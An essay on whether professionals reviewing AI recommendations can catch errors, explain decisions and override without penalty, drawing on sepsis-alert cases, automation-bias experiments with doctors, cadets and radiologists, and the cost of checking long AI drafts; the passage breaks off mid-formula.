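# Whether professionals can detect AI errors, explain their decisions and disagree without penalty

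## The steps from an AI's recommendation to a professional's decision

Many professionals now make decisions using recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Hospital software estimates which patients are developing a dangerous infection, courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a trial date, child-protection agencies score calls to their hotlines, and lawyers, engineers and researchers work from drafts written by chatbots. In most of these settings, a person makes the final decision. Lawmakers and managers usually call this human oversight, and they expect the person to catch the AI's mistakes before they do harm.

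A professional's review of an AI's recommendation is a safeguard only if the professional notices when the AI is wrong, can explain the decision, and can disagree without penalty. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without real power to prevent it.

### From the alert to the hospital's review

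Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, had a patient whom the hospital's software flagged for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. But hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for any flagged patient, she told the Wall Street Journal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. She needed a physician's approval to override the alert, and believed she could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, despite the risk of infection and the added cost, and the test came back negative.

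The hospital described its rules differently. It said it recommends the blood test after an alert but does not require it, and that a nurse who disagrees should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. It also said nobody faces discipline for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care". Whichever account is accurate, Beebe acted on the rules as she understood them.

Her decision passed through several steps, which are easier to see in a system whose designers documented it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, which two emergency departments at a different institution, UC San Diego Health, adopted in December 2022. Every hour, the software calculates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the score passes a threshold, an alert appears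 when the nurse opens the patient's chart, along with the main factors behind the score. The nurse compares the alert with her own judgement from examining the patient and reading the record, then accepts or overrides it. The software records her response as no infection suspected, treatment or tests already under way, or "will notify MD immediately". Finally, the organisation reviews the results. The San Diego team checked the model's accuracy every two weeks and set thresholds below which they would retrain it.

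Professionals can notice an AI's error at the comparison step. They explain their decision when they record it and in any later conversation about it. They disagree when they override the recommendation, but any penalty depends on how the organisation responds afterwards. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish monitoring from intervention. An overseer monitors well if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs, among other things, authority, willingness, and an action that doesn't take too much time or do too much damage to their reputation.

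Each of these can fail even when the others succeed. Beebe noticed a problem and had a reason, the leukaemia, but she complied because she had no account of the software's reasoning to weigh against her own. "I can't know why," she said. "I just have to do it." Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, noticed a problem, explained it and disagreed, but his colleagues took his objection as defiance at the time. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a sepsis flag led the charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, warned that her failing kidneys could not handle the fluid, and refused. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, and the dispute ended only when a physician overheard them and took Hart's side. Scientific American reports that the woman was then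 given a drug to raise her blood pressure instead of fluids, while Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports a slow infusion.

A professional can make a good judgement without recording the reasons for it. Beebe told Scientific American that she sometimes worries about a patient because of how their skin looks or feels. A nurse may be right to act on such an impression but have nothing to write down that would satisfy a reviewer. The response "no infection suspected" likewise records the nurse's conclusion without her reasons.

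### Errors of following and errors of rejecting

An override is a professional's decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. It is a corrective override if the recommendation was wrong. The override rate is the share of all recommendations that professionals override, rightly or wrongly.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a flag prompts a nurse to give fluids to a patient whose kidneys cannot clear them. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The designers of COMPOSER set its threshold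 to catch 80% of sepsis cases, so roughly one case in five would produce no alert, and a nurse who had come to wait for alerts might overlook it.

Algorithm aversion is the reverse tendency, to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it often begins after people see the algorithm make a mistake, and that it can persist despite evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

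Beebe followed a wrong alert that she did not believe, so her case fits neither description. Judged by its outcome, her decision was a commission error, and in a database of alerts and responses it would look the same as the decision of a nurse who had never looked at the patient. The difference is that Beebe followed the alert because of the consequences she would have faced for disagreeing.

A procedural penalty is any burden that an organisation places on overriding an AI's recommendation but not on following it, such as an extra form, a supervisor's signature, closer monitoring, a missed target or discipline. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania built one into its child-protection hotline, where staff see a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the score for a child's removal from home is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation, but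 not to open one. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said that an AI system had prompted them towards choices they thought were against their patients' interests. Of that group, 17% said they could override the system, 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% said they could not override it. The union campaigns against hospitals' use of these tools, so the figures are weak evidence of how common such rules are, but they do suggest that the rules vary widely among nurses, or at least that nurses believe they do.

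Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took a little extra effort.

### When review reduces errors

Any case in which a professional reviews an AI's advice ends in one of four ways.

| | Professional follows the advice | Professional overrides it |
|---|---|---|
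| **AI is right** | Correct decision | Harmful override: a new error |
| **AI is wrong** | The AI's error stands | Corrective override |

Human review removes errors in the bottom right cell and adds them in the top right. Whether it does more good than harm depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its wrong recommendations that the professional overrides, and *f* the share of its right recommendations that the professional overrides. Suppose that the decision is a yes or a no, so that reversing a wrong answer always gives the right one and reversing a right answer always gives a wrong one. Without review, the error rate is *p*. With review it is *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, the AI's errors that slip through plus the errors that the reviewer introduces. The second figure is lower than the first only if

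*p·d* > (1 − *p*)*·f*

More than half of all overrides have to be corrective. This condition is harder to meet when there are more than two options, because a doctor who rightly rejects the AI's diagnosis may then choose another wrong one.

If an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches 40% of them (*d*), 60 errors remain. If the reviewer also overrides 5% of the 900 right recommendations (*f*), this adds 45 errors. The total is then 105, slightly more than the hospital or court would have had with no reviewer. If the reviewer overrides only 2% of the right recommendations, the total falls to 78. With *d* at 40%, the reviewer reduces total errors only if *f* is below about 4.4%.

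If the AI improves until it errs in 2% of cases and *d* stays at 40%, the reviewer has only 20 errors to find and corrects 8 of them. The reviewer could also wrongly change any of the 980 right recommendations, so the tolerable *f* drops to about 0.8%.

| AI errors in 1,000 cases | *f* | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 100 | 2% | 40 | 18 | 78 |
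| 20 | 2% | 8 | about 20 | about 32 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 8 | about 5 | about 17 |

With the same habits, the reviewer who reduced the weaker system's errors from 100 to 78 increases the better system's errors from 20 to about 32. To reduce errors, a reviewer has to be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one with the weaker system, and more than 49 times as likely with the better one. Assuming that the reviewer still overrides 40% of wrong recommendations (*d*) is probably generous, because the mistakes that remain once an AI stops making obvious ones are subtler and may be harder to catch.

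People can make more errors by overriding an AI than they would by always following it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether an asking price was reasonable or too high. Participants saw an AI's verdict on each car, and the cars were chosen so that a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. To be more accurate than the AI alone, participants had to override wrong verdicts at more than three times the rate of right ones. They overrode about 39% of the wrong verdicts and 28% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.4. As a result, they were wrong in about 36% of cases, against 25% for the AI alone. The participants were laypeople paid a fixed £2.50, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals. Trials with physicians and studies of judges' overrides offer closer evidence.

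In the same experiment, accuracy rose even though participants caught fewer of the AI's errors. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with an explanation. Those who saw the fuller display overrode right advice less often (about 23% of the time, compared with 32%), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (about 35%, compared with 44%). Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because participants agreed more often with a system that was usually right, although they were no better at telling its good advice from its bad.

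The break-even condition treats every error as equally harmful, which is often false. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that, for community health workers, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Accepting a wrong answer can lead to a wrong dose, whereas a worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training and her supervisors. With sepsis alerts, wrongly rejecting the alert is often the worse mistake, because a needless blood test does modest harm and an untreated infection can kill. According to Boussina and colleagues, earlier work had found that only about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct at the chosen threshold. At that rate, a nurse who ignored every alert would make 20 mistakes per hundred alerts, and one who acted on every alert would make 80. Acting on every alert is still better than ignoring them all if missing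 a case of sepsis is more than four times as bad as a needless check. Multiplying each side of the inequality by the harm that its errors cause corrects for this, although people will disagree about the weights.

These weights help explain how a system whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth having. After COMPOSER went live, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% predicted by the researchers' statistical model. The study compared periods before and after the launch without a randomised control group, so other changes may account for part of the difference.

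### Why an override rate shows so little

Organisations can easily count overrides, but the override rate, *p·d* + (1 − *p*)*·f*, combines good overrides with bad ones. A manager may therefore be wrong to read a low rate as deference or a high one as vigilance. In the example above, the reviewer who reduced errors from 100 to 78 overrode 58 recommendations in 1,000. Someone who overrode 58 at random would have the same rate but would correct about 6 errors and add about 52, leaving about 146. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a more extreme case, in which an AI is right two times in three, people follow it two times in three, and their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

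In one hospital, a high override rate reflected both good and bad judgement. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, where a rule-based system warned physicians about doses, ages and kidney function. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patients' records and judged each alert and response. Physicians had overridden 92.9% of the alerts. The panel judged 354 alerts irrelevant to the patient and found that physicians were justified in overriding 340 of them. But physicians also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, more than half.

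The study's override rate also depended on how overrides were counted. The hospital's computer logs recorded 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden. The panel counted 355 (92.9%), largely because physicians often withdrew an order after an alert and then re-entered it within 48 hours. The researchers deliberately sampled drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so this rate does not show how often physicians override alerts in general. The reviewers' agreement on whether a response was appropriate was only fair.

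Professionals may doubt an AI's alerts even when they dismiss few of them. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on COMPOSER, treats nurses' dismissal of only 5.9% of alerts as a sign of remarkable "buy-in". But that figure covers only alerts that nurses closed without choosing a response. A nurse who examined the patient and disagreed would have chosen "no infection suspected", which is not counted in the 5.9%. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by promising to notify a physician. If only a fifth of the alerts were correct, then at least a third of all alerts led to such a promise about a patient who was not developing sepsis. Those nurses might have trusted the alerts blindly, or they might have had doubts and sensibly decided to notify a physician anyway because a message takes little effort.

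Better measures estimate *d* and *f* separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software development, recommends planting known faults in the work under review and counting how many the reviewer catches, and comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It says that an operator who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing. That seems right, though such an operator can still do less damage than a careless reviewer. The participants in the used-car study would have made fewer errors if they had accepted every verdict. Planted faults measure only *d*, so to estimate *f* an organisation also has to check what happened when people rejected sound advice.

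The same paper recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the AI misled a professional or the professional would have made the same mistake alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in each image before seeing any AI advice, so the researchers could tell the difference. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a correct initial estimate.

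Outside an experiment, the right answer is also often unknown, and whether anyone learns it depends partly on whether the professional follows or overrides the AI. Because Beebe complied with the alert, the blood went to the laboratory and her hospital learned that the alert was false. If she had trusted her own judgement and skipped the test, and the patient had stayed well, no laboratory result would have shown that her override was correct.

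## Experiments on whether professionals notice wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often professionals miss an AI's errors by writing the errors themselves. They give professionals cases with known answers, attach false advice to some of the cases, and count how often the professionals accept it.

### Doctors with a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues. The 44 participants were physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The training covered what the models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically, so the physicians had reason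 to be careful. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six short written cases. They could use ordinary medical references, and they could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and another 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. The trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The vignettes came in random order so that nobody could guess which were flawed. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

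Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each diagnosis, and sensible next steps. Participants given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The group given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given flawed advice.

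These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six vignettes in the flawed group came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three must be twice the average, at about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the first-choice diagnosis. The physicians would still have put the right diagnosis first in roughly six out of ten flawed cases, assuming the vignettes were about equally hard. Some of them succeeded because they never read the advice.

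The gap between doctors given right and wrong advice is harder to interpret because nobody in the trial worked without AI. It includes both doctors who gave up a correct diagnosis because of the wrong advice and doctors who would have been wrong on their own but whom right advice would have corrected. Only the first group did worse than they would have done without AI. The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, even among trained doctors who are free to ignore it, but it doesn't show how much worse those diagnoses are than ones made without AI.

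### Whether a colleague's error would mislead as much

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from a colleague has a similar effect. If so, the physicians' mistakes may have little to do with automation, and doctors may give weight to any second opinion that sounds competent.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a control group that received the same flawed recommendations but believed a colleague had written them. They would also need a group that received the sound recommendations under a colleague's name, because people might weigh a colleague's advice differently even when it is right. If flawed advice lowered scores by about 14 points regardless of the supposed author, the AI label would have no additional effect. If the drop was larger with the AI label, the difference would be automation bias in the strict sense.

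Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) made a similar comparison in *What is Human in Judgment?*, with future army officers instead of doctors. They asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After answering, the cadets saw a recommendation that the researchers attributed at random to an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

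Participants changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI as after advice from a person. On average, cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, while the public changed 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but in the full survey of 9,000 adults from which the 702 came, people changed their answers significantly more often after AI advice. This gives the objection some support, but only indirectly, because the figures combine right and wrong advice.

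The objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the harm. A patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if it was suggested by a colleague of the doctor rather than a chatbot. But if doctors defer to any confident second opinion, teaching them about the weaknesses of chatbots may do little good, which would fit the poor results of physicians who had just had 20 hours of such teaching. An AI's mistakes can also reach more doctors than a colleague's usually do, because the same system may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

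The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the answer, they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. When only the trials in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions may explain the gap, but they did not test this directly. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice identifications right, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They could not adjust for the three years between the two surveys, during which AI tools became far more familiar.

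The cadets were apparently no better than the public at accepting good advice. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials (516 and 1,592) is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The rejections therefore seem to include people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

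### Errors that show only in the results

A doctor who misses an error may discover it later from what happens to patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn this way. They asked 105 physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

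The classification did not predict who would benefit from the drug, since patients with either label had a 70% chance of recovery with it and a 20% chance without it. But physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to only 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average was 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

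The physicians' choices made the error harder to see. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the others would recover, because more of the first group received the drug. A physician who compared the two groups' overall recovery rates would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, the physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

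In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect. Patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness for the two groups at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, although the correct rating was zero. To see that the drug didn't work, physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

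In this artificial task, participants had no patient histories or test results to consult, and the researchers did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI, so it was reasonable to follow the labels at first. It is more worrying that participants learned so little from 60 outcomes, since the feedback was immediate and unambiguous. A working doctor may wait months to learn how a patient fared, and may never learn how the patient would have fared under a different decision.

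### Time pressure and experience

Professionals often have only seconds or minutes to check a recommendation. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The experts first judged the images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with the AI's estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share that a common form of DNA sequencing requires.

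Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. But in those cases the experts' estimates were further off with the countdown, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Across all images, the experts also moved closer to the AI's figure with the countdown. Their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

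Overall, experts reversed their original judgement to agree with the AI 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. On average, though, the AI brought their estimates closer to the truth. Some of the 38 wrong reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because estimates of this kind vary a good deal and no group judged the images twice without AI for comparison. A countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure in a pathologist's working day, which comes from a backlog of cases.

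Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had felt more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. But those who felt more confident while using the AI tended to move closer to its figure. A professional's confidence in a decision made with AI is therefore weak evidence that they have checked it independently.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows that experience can give only limited protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

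| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the beginners to rate a mammogram correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but they got more than half of those cases wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost identically. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would not know which of them could work well without it.

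### Judging before seeing the advice

Professionals who form an opinion first have something to compare the AI's answer with. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians who made diagnoses with an AI's help. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, both groups deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement, and physicians deferred especially strongly when a written explanation from an LLM came first.

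Seeing the AI's answer first does not always make decisions worse. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis either before or after writing their own. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing it. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

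The two studies are compatible, because deferring to good advice usually raises scores. The researchers in the second study planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well either order helps doctors catch mistakes. Still, among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they consulted the AI, and rose in 52.

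The study also found a problem with asking the doctor to go first. Physicians in that group pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, and the chatbot tended to repeat them, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. A doctor with a wrong diagnosis could therefore take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when the AI was partly repeating the doctor's own answer. To get an independent second opinion, the professional has to record a judgement first and keep it out of the AI's input.

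### Confidence signals

Showing how reliable each recommendation is could help professionals decide which ones to check most carefully. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), the team behind the Pakistani trial, tested two such signals in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other was also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to anchor their expectations. For each recommendation, this group also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, with red for low confidence. The ratings were averages from three LLMs of different families.

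Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the figure is an average over flawed and sound advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed vignettes, the signals raised scores there by about 15 points. The gain on those vignettes would be smaller if green lights also led physicians to accept sound advice they would otherwise have doubted, and larger if red lights led them to doubt some sound advice. Only separate scores for the two kinds of vignette can distinguish these possibilities. A hospital would want those scores because its own mix of flawed and sound advice will be different.

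The physicians received the accuracy figure and the traffic lights together, so the trial cannot show which helped. The traffic lights may also work less well in practice, because they depend on other models disagreeing with a bad recommendation. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may easily spot an error that ChatGPT would not have made by itself, but they may share ChatGPT's own mistakes, in which case the light could be green.

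People can also respond to a confidence signal that carries no information. In the West Point experiment, some recommendations were described as coming from a source that had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others from a source still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time for the tested source and 4.6% for the other, while the public hardly distinguished between them. The researchers present the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had randomised whether each recommendation was correct, so the tested source was no more reliable. Trusting tested sources more would help the cadets if the labels were honest, but would mislead them if a supplier exaggerated its testing.

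### Explanations

An explanation might expose a mistake by showing the reasoning behind it, or it might make the mistake more convincing. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, some participants in the dermatology study saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw similar images, a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, or a plain-language explanation from an LLM.

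For laypeople, the written explanations had the largest effects, raising accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowering it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a persuasive explanation accompanied wrong advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that experts can test an explanation against what they already know. For a less experienced user, he said, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

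The physicians' steady performance is hard to reconcile with the falls in the Pakistani trial and the mammogram experiment. Being able to examine the skin image does not seem to explain the difference, because the radiologists had images too. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which may have made the radiologists less vigilant. The dermatology result is too isolated to support a general claim that doctors are immune to persuasive explanations.

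The form of the explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases with CT or MRI images. Their accuracy improved most when the LLM set out its reasoning step by step, and they were more likely to follow wrong advice when it gave a list of possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning may help because it gives radiologists more claims to check against the image than a list does.

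A physician in the trial by Everett and colleagues caught an error this way. The chatbot's analysis referred to the patient's fever. The physician pointed out that the case description reported no fever, and the chatbot agreed that a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) did not count as one. If the chatbot had given only a diagnosis, the physician would not have had this claim to check.

### The kind of error and the effort of correcting it

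Some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. In this annotation experiment, people corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. The workers were not professionals in the field, but the researchers varied the type of error, which studies of doctors seldom do.

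Workers caught 82% of slips such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of errors in which the figure came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors they could not recognise without understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 seconds against 55), so the errors did not generally make them pause. This supports the concern that reviewers will catch fewer of an AI's errors as those errors become subtler.

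Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to enter a figure missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Whether the extra effort does net harm depends on the break-even condition.

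Workers who had been more sceptical about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the scores were wrong, so suspicion improved scores more than it would with an accurate AI, and sceptics may not be better reviewers elsewhere. Among the physicians Vinas and colleagues tested, attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

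### Planted errors and daily work

Vignette experiments include far more errors than a good AI would make. Half of the recommendations given to the flawed group in the Pakistani trial were wrong, as were 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. Some real systems do worse, including sepsis software whose alerts are mostly false, but many are wrong only occasionally. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A doctor who has seen a chatbot give 200 good answers may be less watchful than one who has just seen three bad ones in an hour. In that respect, the experiments could underestimate how often professionals accept wrong advice.

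The experiments could also overestimate how often professionals miss wrong advice. A doctor reading a vignette has less to notice than one at the bedside, and no patient suffers if the doctor is careless. Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids, noticed the patient's dialysis catheter, which a written case might not have mentioned.

Real cases also require doctors to gather information during the consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on LLM support for diagnosis comes from static written cases or structured tasks, which do not require this. In a consultation, unlike in a vignette that supplies every test result in advance, a wrong suggestion can influence which questions the doctor asks and which tests the doctor orders. The doctor may then never collect the finding that would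 have exposed the mistake.

Most of these experiments also measure only commission errors. Omission errors are harder to test this way because a participant who is reading a recommendation already knows there is something to check. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect omissions. No participant in these studies needed a supervisor's permission to disagree, either. Someone who catches every planted error in a vignette might still follow advice at work that they know is wrong, like Melissa Beebe, the nurse with the false sepsis alert.

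There is less evidence from real clinics, and it addresses whether doctors copy AI advice rather than whether they notice errors in it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their own notes. They trained a classifier to identify which notes came from doctors whose patients had used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors who paid the chatbot little attention would have produced the same result. The comparison also does not show what doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

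Researchers could next plant errors in live work, as some specialists recommend for software. In medicine, they would have to show a doctor false advice about a real patient, which would be safe only if they withdrew it before the doctor acted on it. They would then learn whether the doctor noticed the error immediately, but not whether the doctor would have caught it later, when a test result or the patient's condition contradicted the AI.

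## Checking long AI work in law, software and research

A lawyer who reads a chatbot's draft of a brief has dozens of claims to check, whereas a doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis has one. Each case the brief cites must exist, support the lawyer's point and still be good law. If a brief has 40 citations and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of such briefs will contain at least one bad citation. If only one of the 40 is bad, a lawyer who spot-checks 10 will miss it three times out of four.

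A false statement in a fluent draft looks like the true ones around it, so careful reading is not enough to catch it. ChatGPT invented police testimony for a lawyer's filing in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A reader would have had to check the trial record to be sure the testimony was false. Similarly, an engineer has to run a program or trace its logic, and a scientist has to look at the data behind a summary.

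### What full checking costs

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each receive an AI's draft of a one-page brief that uses figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief without AI would take 90 minutes. One analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6. A manager who considers only the time taken will prefer the second analyst, whose brief still contains two wrong figures that someone else will have to find.

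Claims about AI's speed often leave out the work of checking its output. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of AI models on professional tasks, it said the models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. If an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures, GPT-5 speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.12 to 1.39. At the lower figure, the expert saves about a tenth of the time. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the gain to a factor of 3.6 even if GPT-5 never made a mistake. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that limit won't change unless experts review faster or review less.

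### When a more accurate AI produces worse work

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model how much checking a worker will choose to do. The worker has a fixed number of hours, *C*. Each task takes a set-up time *t*₀, after which the AI attempts it and fails with probability *q*. The worker then spends time *t* checking, and corrects a wrong output with probability 1 − e^(−*t*), so each extra minute achieves less than the one before. The expected number of tasks that end up right is

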